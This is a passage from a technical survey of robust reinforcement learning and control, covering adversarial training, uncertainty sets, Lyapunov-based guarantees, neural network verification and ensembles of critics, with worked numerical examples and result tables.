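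All of this assumes that the model class contains the true system. In a variant of Doyle's example, Lee and colleagues let the learner estimate one part of the input's effect but fix the other part at a value that is wrong by ε. The estimate converges to the right value, but an excess cost proportional to ε²H remains no matter how much data the learner collects.

### Training with perturbations and adversaries

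If the objective causes the fragility, one remedy is to change the controller's training conditions. Venkataraman and Seiler, who had found that reinforcement learning reproduces the fragility of Doyle's example, proposed in 2018 to perturb the plant's input randomly during training.

For the scalar system x + u, the optimal K falls from 0.618 to 0.554 if the actuator's strength varies independently at each step with a standard deviation of 50 percent. The loop then tolerates an actuator up to 3.61 times its nominal strength, instead of 3.24, and the average cost without perturbations rises by only 0.8 percent. But the worst-case gain increases from 1.90 to 2.06, so training with one kind of error can make the controller more sensitive to another.

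A stronger version replaces the random perturbations with an adversary that learns too. In a scheme that Lerrel Pinto and co-authors proposed for neural policies in 2017, the adversary trains against a fixed controller, then the controller trains against the fixed adversary, and so on. In 2020, Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this alternation can destabilise even a linear system with one state and exact gradients. With suitable signs, their example is

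x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 0.45u(t) + 0.15w(t),

where the controller plays u = kx and the adversary w = lx. The controller pays x² + u² − 2.0736w² at each step, which corresponds to a worst-case gain limit of 1.44. At the equilibrium, k is 5.50 and l is 0.88.

Suppose training starts with k = 4.6 and no adversary. The loop is stable, since x shrinks to 0.63x at each step, but its worst-case gain is 1.91, above the limit. The adversary can then keep improving its objective by raising l until the loop becomes unstable at l = 2.47, so its training problem has no solution.

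Starting from a robust controller doesn't prevent the second failure. With k = 6.6, the worst-case gain is 1.37, and the adversary's best response is l = −2.56. If the controller then trains against this fixed adversary, its net cost per step is (1 + k²)x² minus 13.6x², the term contributed by the adversary's disturbance. The net cost is negative once k drops below 3.55, so keeping x large lowers the total. The total cost falls without limit as k approaches 2.92, where the loop becomes unstable.

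The double-loop algorithm of Zhang and colleagues fixes this problem by finding the adversary's best response in an inner loop before each change to the controller. The outer loop then updates the controller with a single natural gradient step. If the initial controller meets the worst-case gain limit and the steps are small enough, every later controller also meets it, and the algorithm converges to the equilibrium. In the example, the largest safe steps take k from 6.6 to 5.78, then 5.52, then 5.50.

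Zhang and colleagues propose a preliminary phase for initial controllers that are stable but not robust enough. The learner changes each entry of K slightly, measures the effect on the worst-case gain, and adjusts K to reduce the gain until it is below the limit. In their simulation, this worked for the initial controller k = 4.6, and even single alternating steps converged afterward. However, the procedure requires a way to measure the worst-case gain, and they don't prove that the procedure always succeeds.

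In their simulations, simpler schemes, such as updating both players at once, also usually converged from a robust initial controller. But when the adversary took several steps for each step of the controller, training sometimes failed even from a robust start.

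## Why the guarantees weaken for neural policies

The guarantees so far apply to problems with finitely many states and actions, or to linear systems with quadratic costs. A deep actor-critic agent controlling a simulated robot falls outside both cases, because the states and actions are continuous, the robot's dynamics are nonlinear, and the policy and critic are neural networks. Some difficulties already exist in the simpler settings, such as the exponential number of samples that strong risk aversion can require and the unmanageable number of beliefs in Bayesian planning. The rest arise because assumptions that hold for tabular or linear models fail for neural networks or real machines.

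### Physical parameters act in every state

The robust Bellman equation requires a rectangular uncertainty set, in which the adversary chooses separately in each state. Grand-Clément suggests checking whether any unknown parameter affects the transitions out of two different states. If one does, the set is generally not rectangular.

In robotics, most unknowns fail this check. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses simulated robots with two or three uncertain physical constants. For the Half-Cheetah, these are ground friction (0.1 to 4.0, nominally 0.4), torso mass (0.1 to 7.0, nominally 6.36) and back-thigh mass (0.1 to 3.0, nominally 1.53). All three affect the robot throughout a run.

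A rectangular uncertainty set lets an adversary change a parameter during a run, even if the real parameter is fixed. Suppose a cart has an unknown mass between 0.5 and 2 kilograms, and a controller pushes it from rest with a force of 1 newton for one second, then brakes with the same force for one second. The cart comes to rest whatever its mass is, because it speeds up and slows down at the same rate. But a rectangular adversary can set the mass to 0.5 kilograms while the cart speeds up and 2 kilograms while it slows down, which leaves it moving at 1.5 metres per second. An agent that plans against this adversary prepares for that outcome, although no fixed mass could produce it.

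The best argument for rectangular sets is still that they give a conservative estimate of the worst case and allow for constants that drift over time. Computing a policy's worst-case return over the exact set is NP-hard in general, but that result concerns sets with many linked parameters. With three constants, a designer can try ten values of each and simulate the policy on all 1,000 combinations. The lowest return is a useful estimate of the worst case but not a guarantee, since the return could be lower between the grid points.

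Learning is also harder to analyze without rectangularity. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that, for a non-rectangular set, its regret analysis may need an extra factor that depends on how far the set is from being rectangular.

### KL balls around a deterministic simulator

A KL ball excludes every transition that has zero probability under the nominal model. Standard robot simulators are deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. A KL ball around such a simulator therefore contains only the nominal transition, and the robust backup equals the ordinary one for every radius. The same is true of chi-square balls.

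Adding noise to the simulator helps only in proportion to the noise. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, use the fact that for a small radius, the worst case over a KL ball is approximately

E[V(s′)] − √(2δ · Var(V(s′))).

Suppose a designer adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the next position, and the value is proportional to the position. The formula is then exact, and a ball of radius 0.02 covers shifts in the average position of up to 0.002. Covering a model error that shifts it by 0.1 would require a radius of 50. The protection a given radius provides therefore depends on the noise the designer chose to add.

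In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) build a robust version of soft actor-critic using KL balls. They learn the nominal model from recorded data with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates random next states. In a deterministic task, any spread in these states comes from the network's imperfect fit. That spread lets the adversary reweight the possible next states, but the radius then measures distance from the fitted network rather than the simulator. On five continuous control tasks, the method achieved up to 9.8 times the average reward of ordinary SAC under perturbations. The convergence proof for its policy iteration assumes a finite number of actions, so it doesn't cover these tasks.

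Wasserstein balls avoid the degeneracy. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) points out that uncertainty sets based on optimal transport work for both deterministic and random transitions. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around a single next state s₀ contains every distribution whose average distance from s₀ is at most ρ. If the value changes by at most L per unit of distance, the robust backup is at least V(s₀) − Lρ.

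This bound is only useful if the value function is smooth enough. Suppose the value is 10 on safe ground and 0 beyond the edge of a cliff, and ρ is 0.1. If s₀ is 0.5 from the edge, the adversary can move a fifth of the probability over it, which lowers the backup to 8. If s₀ is 0.1 from the edge, the adversary can move all of the probability over it, which lowers the backup to 0. Because the value jumps at the edge, it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. A method that estimates the worst case from the critic's slope at s₀ would predict no drop in either case, because the slope there is zero.

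The backup can sometimes be computed exactly. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes how duality turns it into a finite-dimensional convex program when the nominal distribution has finitely many outcomes. The computation still requires minimizing V(s′) + λ · distance(s′, s₀) over all next states s′, where λ ≥ 0 is the dual variable. With a neural critic, the problem is convex in λ but generally not in s′.

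### Contraction and projection

Value iteration converges because the ordinary and robust Bellman operators are both contractions, meaning that each update reduces the largest error across all states to at most γ times its previous size.

A network usually can't store the result of each update exactly, as a table can, so training replaces the result with a close function that the network can represent, typically the one with the smallest average squared error on the data. This projection can increase the largest error by more than the Bellman operator reduces it.

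Two states are enough to show this. Suppose a critic has one weight w and assigns the value w to state 1 and 2w to state 2. Both states lead to state 2 and every reward is zero, so the true values are zero. With γ = 0.99, the Bellman update assigns 1.98w to both states. No single weight gives both states the same nonzero value, and the best least-squares fit with equal emphasis on the two states is

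(1 × 1.98w + 2 × 1.98w)/(1² + 2²) = 1.188w.

The weight therefore grows by 18.8 percent per update and is about 5,500 times its initial size after 50 updates. Without the projection, the error would have shrunk.

*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) gives a condition under which Q-learning converges with a critic that is linear in fixed features. Roughly, the data must cover the actions that look best under every setting of the weights, by a margin that grows as γ approaches 1. In the version posted in 2026, the condition can hold only for γ below 0.71 if the feature vectors have the same norm for all actions. The authors concede that practical problems will seldom meet the condition.

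For robust Q-learning, Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, prove a result for every γ below 1. Their method has two main ingredients. One deals with the chi-square backup, which equals

max over η of { η − √(1 + δ) · √(E[max(η − V(s′), 0)²]) }.

A single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation but not of its square root. Mandal and colleagues therefore remove the root with the identity √z = min over u > 0 of { z/(2u) + u/2 } and learn both η and u from features. They also keep u above a small floor ℓ to stabilise the gradients, which changes the backup by at most √(1 + δ) · ℓ/2.

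The learner also uses a frozen target. It holds the old value function fixed while it processes a long block of data, and updates the target only at the end of the block, so each block is an ordinary fitting problem. The proof applies the contraction of the exact robust operator from one block to the next and treats the projection as an added error, so the projected operator need not be a contraction.

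The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, features that are not redundant, and a single trajectory that keeps returning to all state-action pairs often enough. If the features are rich enough to reach an accuracy of ε, the required trajectory length grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes 64 times as much data. If they aren't, an approximation error remains however much data the learner collects. In the two-state example this error is large, so freezing the target wouldn't guarantee accurate values there. Mandal and colleagues also trained a neural version on a pendulum task, which the theorem doesn't cover.

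Approximating the worst case can weaken the contraction too. Wang and Zhang replace the adversary with the standard-deviation penalty from their small-radius formula. They prove that the new operator is a contraction if γ(1 + √(2δ)) is below 1. At γ = 0.99, this requires a radius δ below about 0.00005. They report that their method also works in many problems with much larger radii, where this proof doesn't apply.

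*Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the setting of deep reinforcement learning. The states and actions are continuous, and the uncertainty set can be a Wasserstein, total variation, KL or chi-square ball. A diffusion model learns the nominal dynamics from recorded transitions, and the agent then alternates between estimating a robust critic and updating the policy. Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall in the robust return by terms for errors in the critic and the nominal model, and for the regularisation of the policy. The bounds require that the data cover the relevant states and actions and that the functions involved are sufficiently regular, conditions that a designer can rarely verify for a high-dimensional robot.

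### How critic errors grow

Even when the updates converge, small errors in the critic can have large effects. Suppose each update of the value function is off by at most ε in any state. Past errors shrink by a factor of γ per update, so the accumulated error is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). A policy that acts greedily on a value function with error e loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ) compared with the optimal policy. Together, these steps bound the loss by

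2γε/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99, the two steps multiply the error by 100 and then by 198, a total factor of 19,800. The derivation uses only the contraction property, so it also applies to the robust operator with a rectangular uncertainty set.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can't exceed 100. An error of ε = 0.01 per update then gives a bound of 198, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 100. To bring the bound below 100, ε must be below about 0.005 in every state, which is 0.005 percent of the range of returns.

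Evaluating each policy more thoroughly does not improve the bound. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) gives the same bound however many Bellman updates the algorithm applies before each change to the policy. The factor can be larger when ε is defined differently. In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² multiplies an error that has already accumulated over many projections. Relative to the error of a single projection, the total factor can reach 1.98 million at γ = 0.99.

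These are worst-case figures, and the actual loss can be far smaller. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) proves that if the value function converges, the factor drops to γ/(1 − γ), or 99 at γ = 0.99. The factor then multiplies the spread of the error, so overestimating every state by the same amount causes no loss. Another constant accounts for policies that visit states where data is scarce. Deep actor-critic training doesn't guarantee that the value function converges, since the policy and the critic keep changing together.

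The largest error is also hard to measure. Suppose a critic is wrong by 10 in one state out of a million and correct everywhere else. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, and a random test set would probably not include that state. But if the critic overestimates the state's value, training tends to push the policy toward it.

### Searching for the worst case

A robustness guarantee is a lower bound on the policy's return over the whole uncertainty set. When the policy and the adversary are both neural networks, the return is generally not concave in the policy's weights or convex in the adversary's. Gradient training can then stop at an adversary that is only locally the worst, or fail to converge. The return against an adversary found by training is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, so it does not establish a guarantee.

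Training can cycle, as in this two-player game. The agent picks x between −1 and 1, the adversary picks y in the same range, and the agent receives (x − y)². If the agent commits first, the adversary copies its choice, so the guaranteed payoff is 0. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is y = 0, and the agent gets 1. These values differ, so the game has no saddle point, which is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by deviating alone. If the players take turns, the agent moves to 1, the adversary follows, the agent moves to −1, the adversary follows, and so on. Stopping right after the agent's move to −1 gives a payoff of 4 against the current adversary, although the agent's true worst case is 0.

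Even local solutions are hard to find in general. Bernasconi (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proves that finding local min-max points is PPAD-hard even when the only constraint on each variable is its own interval. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria, and researchers know of no efficient algorithm for its hardest members. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) shows that no algorithm of the gradient-descent type can solve the general problem efficiently, even if it only has to find an approximate stationary point. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) proves PPAD-hardness results for objectives as simple as quadratics.

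These results concern the hardest instances, so adversarial training may still work in practice, as ordinary network training does despite being non-convex. But the analogy is limited, because efficient algorithms can find approximate stationary points in ordinary non-convex minimisation, whereas in min-max problems they can do so when the adversary's problem is convex for every policy. This is a good reason to use KL or chi-square balls with a frozen critic, which reduce the adversary's problem to a search over one or two numbers. Wang and Zhang's standard-deviation penalty removes the adversary altogether. An adversary network that pushes a robot around lacks this structure, and in the one-state linear example, alternating training became unstable even with exact gradients.

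### From linear to nonlinear robust control

For a linear system, H-infinity control reduces to a Riccati equation, because the worst-case cost is a quadratic function xᵀPx. With 17 state variables, P has 153 unknown entries. For general dynamics dx/dt = f(x, u, w), the worst-case cost V can have any shape. If V is smooth, it must satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation

min over u of max over w of { c(x, u) − γ²|w|² + ∇V(x) · f(x, u, w) } = 0

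at every state x, where c is the cost rate and γ is the limit on the worst-case gain.

The classical numerical method puts a grid over the state space and requires an explicit model of the dynamics at every grid point. The usual Half-Cheetah observation has 17 numbers, so a grid with ten points per dimension has 10¹⁷ points. At four bytes per point, storing V alone would take 400 petabytes. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly six dimensions on standard hardware.

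Most recent work on this equation concerns Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the set of states from which the worst disturbance can force the system into an unsafe region within a given time. DeepReach, an earlier method, replaces the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the equation at sampled states. According to *ConDR* (2026), such methods recover the exact solution only as the remaining error in the equation goes to zero over the whole domain. *ConDR* changes the training target so that the computed unsafe set should be too large rather than too small. This makes errors less dangerous, but safety still depends on how closely the network matches the target.

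In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) learn values by repeated game-theoretic Bellman updates in discrete time. For dynamics that are linear in the control and the disturbance, they report accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions, far more than a grid can handle. However, accuracy on benchmarks does not bound the error in untested states.

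An older way to avoid the dimension problem is to linearise, replacing f by its slope at an operating point. For a pendulum, this replaces sin θ by θ. The difference is 0.5 percent of θ at 10 degrees, 17 percent at 60 degrees and 36 percent at 90 degrees. Robust control can treat the difference as a disturbance, but a wider operating range requires a larger disturbance bound, and when the bound is large enough, no controller satisfies the design conditions.

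Contacts cause a different problem. The ground exerts no force on a robot's foot until the foot touches down, and then the force rises steeply. A linear model of the airborne leg therefore contains no information about the ground, and a model of the standing leg is wrong as soon as the foot lifts. A disturbance bound could cover both cases only by allowing any stiffness from zero to that of the floor. A running robot also has no fixed operating point, since it switches between these cases several times per second.

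### Projecting a neural policy onto stabilising actions

Some guarantees survive if the designer restricts what the network can do. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, start from a system of the form

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖.

The matrices are known, and w can be any disturbance or model error within the bound, including one that depends nonlinearly on x and u. A standard convex program produces a robust linear controller and a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx, which measures how far the system is from its target. Under this controller, V shrinks at a rate of at least α for every allowed w.

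At each state, Donti and colleagues then compute the set of all actions that make V shrink at this rate in the worst case. The system uses the network's proposed action if it lies in this set, and otherwise uses the closest action in the set. The set is convex, and it is never empty because it always contains the linear controller's action. If D = 0, a simple formula gives the correction.

For example, let dx/dt = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, V = x² and α = 1. The worst disturbance adds x² to dV/dt, so the condition dV/dt ≤ −αV becomes 2x² + 2xu + x² ≤ −x². For positive x, this means u ≤ −2x. At x = 1, the projection leaves a proposal of −3 unchanged and replaces a proposal of −1.2 with −2. The projection enforces the condition for any network weights, so the policy is stable during training as well as afterwards.

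The table shows the average quadratic cost over 50 simulated episodes. Each cell gives the cost under the original dynamics first, then the cost under disturbances optimised against that method. RARL is the adversarial training scheme of Pinto and co-authors, and PPO is the policy gradient method without protection.

| Task | PPO | RARL | Robust LQR | PPO with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, D = 0 | 21 / unstable | 27 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
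| Synthetic, D ≠ 0 | 82 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Planar quadrotor | 7.7 / 137.6 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

Under the original dynamics, PPO with projection had a 16 to 87 percent lower cost than robust LQR, the linear controller with the same stability guarantee. Under adversarial disturbances, both controllers remained stable, but the projected policy's cost was more than twice that of robust LQR on one synthetic task and nine times as high on the microgrid. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees stability but not low cost. RARL became unstable on both synthetic tasks, although it slightly outperformed robust LQR on the cart-pole and the quadrotor, even under adversarial disturbances.

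The systems tested are small. The synthetic ones have five state variables and three inputs, the cart-pole has four state variables, and the planar quadrotor has six. For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, w is the linearisation error, and its bound holds only in a region around the equilibrium. Donti and colleagues therefore start each episode in a smaller region, from which the decreasing Lyapunov function keeps the system where the bound holds. The guarantee also assumes continuous time, but the simulations update the action every 0.01 to 0.05 seconds. To apply the guarantee to the Half-Cheetah, a designer would first need a useful disturbance bound that covers its contacts.

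### Learning with contraction metrics

Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, aim for guarantees along a whole path instead of around one equilibrium. Contraction here refers to trajectories of the physical system, not to Bellman updates. A contraction metric M(x) measures the distance between neighbouring trajectories. If that distance shrinks at a rate λ, then a small gap δx between two trajectories satisfies

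‖δx(t)‖ ≤ √(m₂/m₁) · ‖δx(0)‖ · exp(−λt),

where m₁ and m₂ are lower and upper bounds on the metric. With m₂/m₁ = 4 and λ = 1, a gap may at first double, but after three seconds it is at most a tenth of its initial size.

Their algorithm, CARL, learns an approximate model of the dynamics, then trains one network to produce metrics and another as the policy, using PPO with a reward based on the metrics. Cho and colleagues tested it in four simulated environments, from a car with four state variables to a quadrotor with ten, and on a wheeled robot, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged robot. They report that it tracked paths better than the baselines and was robust to errors in the learned model.

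Cho and colleagues assume smooth dynamics in which the control enters linearly, and bounded sets of states and controls. Under these assumptions, they prove that an optimal policy for their reward brings trajectories together over time. They also give conditions under which a policy tolerates errors in the learned dynamics. But PPO does not guarantee an optimal policy, so the stability theorem doesn't certify the trained network, even though the method succeeded when tested on a ten-dimensional quadrotor.

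### How large a certified system can be

A certificate for a trained network requires a separate proof that a condition holds at every state in a region. A verifier typically divides the region into boxes and computes a guaranteed range for the network's output on each one. If the range is too wide to show whether the condition holds, the verifier splits the box. Halving every side produces 64 smaller boxes in six dimensions, 4,096 in twelve and 131,072 in seventeen, so verification has its own version of the grid problem. Better bounds and selective splitting reduce the number of boxes, but the number still grows with dimension.

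*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) shows that training can succeed on systems that are hard to verify. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, the estimated region from which the controller recovers had on average more than 150,000 times the volume of the previous best, or a factor of about seven in each dimension. Formal verification proved that the system can never leave a certain set around the target. For a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state variables, training consistently produced a working controller, but the region of recovery is only an estimate because verification is difficult in higher dimensions.

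Several works from 2026 certify systems of similar or smaller size under different assumptions:

- *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) treats a planar quadrotor with six state variables and a bounded side wind. The required decrease can fail only within a small ball around the target.
- *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) bounds the states that a quadrotor can reach over several steps under a neural controller. The model has six state variables and is linear.
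- *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) finds certificates for random systems with three to five dimensions, on which an earlier method failed.
- *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) verifies a controller for a magnetically levitated ball, which has three state variables.

Six dimensions is not a proven limit. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), for example, trains controllers and contraction metrics together, using a scalable method for bounding network outputs to give the trained pair a formal guarantee. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) instead restricts the form of the Lyapunov network and certifies an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system. But a formal certificate would be much easier to obtain for a twelve-dimensional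 quadrotor than for the Half-Cheetah, which has more state variables and makes and breaks contact with the ground.

A certificate also covers only the model that the verifier analysed. For example, the stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small neural network trained to approximate them, because this removes the trigonometric functions and makes verification easier. A successful proof shows that the controller stabilises the approximation. To extend the result to the original equations, one would also have to bound the approximation error throughout the region and show that the Lyapunov function still decreases despite this error.

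## Ensembles of critics

Formal verification is infeasible for most deep actor-critic agents, so designers usually pursue the more modest goal of keeping critic errors from distorting the policy. The standard tool is an ensemble of critics trained in parallel, with the spread of their estimates serving as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

### How a policy exploits its critic

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy that maximises the critic picks the action with the highest estimate, which averages 1.54 even though each estimate is unbiased. The next Bellman update carries this error into the value of the preceding state, and at γ = 0.99 a constant error per update adds up to 100 times its size.

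An agent that keeps interacting with its environment can correct such errors, because it tries the overrated action and gets a worse result than it predicted. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset, so the errors go uncorrected.

A second critic with independent errors helps because, on average, it does not overrate the action that the first critic rates highest. In the example, its estimate for that action averages 0. *Learning to Run with Actor-Critic Ensemble* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to a simulated skeleton that runs past obstacles. The critic usually gave low scores to actions that led to a fall, but a single actor proposed no alternatives, and the skeleton fell in 25 of 100 test runs. Choosing among the proposals of ten actors reduced this to 7 falls with one critic and 4 with the average of ten critics. Most of the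 improvement therefore came from having more actions to choose from, and the difference between 7 and 4 falls could be due to chance.

### Rules for combining critics

The earliest rule for using an ensemble of critics in deep reinforcement learning was designed for exploration. Bootstrapped DQN, which Ian Osband and co-authors introduced in 2016, picks a critic at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the end. This imitates posterior sampling by treating each critic as a draw from the agent's belief. If the critics disagree about a distant state, some will rate it highly, and the agent will go there when it follows one of them.

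Later rules aim to prevent overestimation. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these rules must separately specify which value goes into the critics' training target r + γQ(s′, a′) and which value the policy maximises.

| Method | Value in the target | Value the policy maximises |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 (2018) | Minimum of two critics | One critic |
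| SAC (2018) | Minimum of two | Minimum of two |
| REDQ (2021) | Minimum of a random pair out of ten | Mean of all ten |
| SAC-N (2021) | Minimum of all N | Minimum of all N |

REDQ learns from little data by updating its critics 20 times per environment step. Reusing the same transitions so often amplifies errors, which the random pairs and the averaging are meant to counteract.

SAC-N, an offline method by Gaon An and co-authors, can need many critics because critics trained on the same data often extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose two critics both give a recorded action a value of 10, and their estimates rise by 1 and 1.2 per unit as the action moves away from the data. One unit away, the minimum of the two estimates is 11, so maximizing it moves the policy away from the data. If the slopes were 1 and −1, the minimum would be 9. EDAC, from the same paper, therefore trains the critics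 to have different slopes, so a smaller ensemble is enough.

Taking the minimum separately for each action can also be too pessimistic. If one critic values two actions at 10 and 0 and another values them at 0 and 10, both minimums are 0, but an agent that picks each action with probability 1/2 can expect 5 whichever critic is right. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalises SAC-N by replacing the minimum with an uncertainty set over the values of all actions in a state. Such a set can keep each critic's two values together, so that the random choice is valued at 5 instead of 0.

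### How pessimistic the minimum is

For independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the minimum lies below the mean by the following amounts on average:

| Number of critics | Average distance below the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

The penalty grows very slowly with the number of critics, so becoming more cautious by adding critics takes a lot of compute. A designer can instead subtract a multiple of the critics' spread from their mean, and with ten critics can choose a penalty of 2.5σ directly.

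The minimum of the critics' estimates can still exceed the true value. If each critic is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, two critics are both too high a quarter of the time, and ten are all too high about once in a thousand. A policy that searches a thousand actions would still find about one that all ten critics overrate.

Assuming that the critics' errors are independent is also optimistic, because critics that learn from the same data normally have errors in common. Suppose each critic's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.5. The minimum of ten critics is then 0.77 below their mean on average. If the shared part is +1, the minimum still overestimates the value by 0.23 on average, and this overestimate can't be detected from the spread of the critics.

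Too much pessimism is also harmful. When the target uses the minimum over critics, the penalty recurs at every step. If the spread σ is the same everywhere and γ = 0.99, taking the minimum of two critics lowers values by about 56σ in total, and the minimum of ten by about 152σ. If the spread is larger in unfamiliar states, the agent will avoid them even when it is supposed to explore.

### Learning how pessimistic to be

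Werge and colleagues let the agent adjust its pessimism during training. Their method, AEA, uses

mean + κ · δ

in the target, where δ is the average absolute difference between pairs of critics and a negative κ means pessimism. For two critics, κ = −0.5 gives exactly the minimum. For normal errors, the minimum of ten corresponds on average to κ = −1.36.

After each step in the environment, the agent compares the targets in a batch with the critics' current estimates. If most targets are below these estimates, κ rises by a small amount, and if most are above, it falls. A second parameter, which sets the optimism of the value that the policy maximises, moves in the opposite direction. In the experiments, the target became pessimistic, while the value that the policy maximises stayed neutral or became optimistic.

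The table shows typical final returns on some of the 14 simulated control tasks, from ten runs per method with ten critics, 20 updates per step and 300,000 steps.

| Task | AEA | REDQ | SAC with the minimum of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,744 | 4,828 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,661 | 8,678 | 5,425 |
| Humanoid | 5,376 | 5,404 | 5,341 |
| Hopper-stand | 935 | 109 | 0 |
| Humanoid-stand | 665 | 559 | 9 |
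| Quadruped-walk | 947 | 932 | 112 |
| Walker-run | 741 | 649 | 258 |

Taking the minimum of ten critics failed almost completely on several tasks, as one would expect from excessive pessimism. AEA scored highest of five methods on 10 of the 14 tasks, but on five of those ten its lead over REDQ was smaller than REDQ's standard deviation between runs. With two critics and one update per step, AEA performed about as well as existing methods.

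Werge and colleagues also prove that AEA converges for very wide networks if κ stays within a range that guarantees the Bellman update is a contraction. With ten critics and γ = 0.99, that range is only about −0.009 to 0.009, while taking the minimum of two critics corresponds to κ = −0.5. The theorem therefore covers only very slight pessimism. Its condition is stricter than necessary, since the update that uses the minimum of two critics is also a contraction.

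Werge and colleagues also show that the variance of AEA's target shrinks in proportion to 1/N, whereas REDQ's stays fixed because it uses only two critics at a time. This assumes independent errors, and they concede that a shared data buffer violates the assumption. If the errors of any two critics have a correlation of 0.5, the mean of ten critics is only as precise as the mean of 1.8 independent ones. The adjustment rule can't detect shared errors either, because it compares the target with the critics' own estimates rather than with measured returns.

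### Bootstrapped targets are not samples of the value

Many methods treat the ensemble as an approximate Bayesian posterior over the value function. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) argues that this interpretation is wrong whenever the critics learn from bootstrapped targets, which contain the critic's own estimate of the next state's value.

If state A always leads to state B with a reward of 0, B is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, then A is worth 9. But if the critic's current estimate for B is 4, every target for A is 3.6. After a thousand of these targets, a Bayesian regression that treats them as noisy measurements of A's value will have a posterior concentrated tightly around 3.6. Measured returns would have revealed the mistake, but the targets are computed from the critic's wrong estimate for B.

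In general, the average of the target r + γQ̂(s′, a′) is the Bellman operator applied to the current critic Q̂, not the true value Q. The data therefore supports a posterior over Bellman operators, and Fellows and colleagues build their method on that:

1. For a critic Q̂ with weights ω, they model the targets with a distribution whose mean B̂(s, a) depends on unknown parameters φ, and put a prior on φ.
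2. Bayes' rule gives a posterior over φ. Averaging B̂ over this posterior gives the Bayesian Bellman operator. The result depends on ω, because the targets do.
3. They then look for weights ω at which Q̂ equals its own Bayesian Bellman update, by minimising the squared difference between the two. The gradient has to include the effect of ω on the posterior, which earlier methods left out.

In the example, the second step gives an update of 3.6 for A, which is correct for the operator. The third step keeps changing the critic until its value for A is 0.9 times its value for B and its value for B fits the data from B.

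Fellows and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the posterior concentrates on the true Bellman operator or, if the model can't represent that operator, on the closest one it can. In the second case, the uncertainty disappears although the answer is still wrong, as it did for the observer who modelled an alternating machine as a fair coin. The proof requires bounded critics, data that covers the state space and a single best set of parameters.

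The neural version uses an ensemble of critics, each with its own actor, random prior and slowly updated copy that supplies its targets. Such copies are common in deep reinforcement learning, and in the theory there is a Bayesian reason for them, because the critic and the estimated Bellman update are separate quantities. The agent picks one actor at random for each episode.

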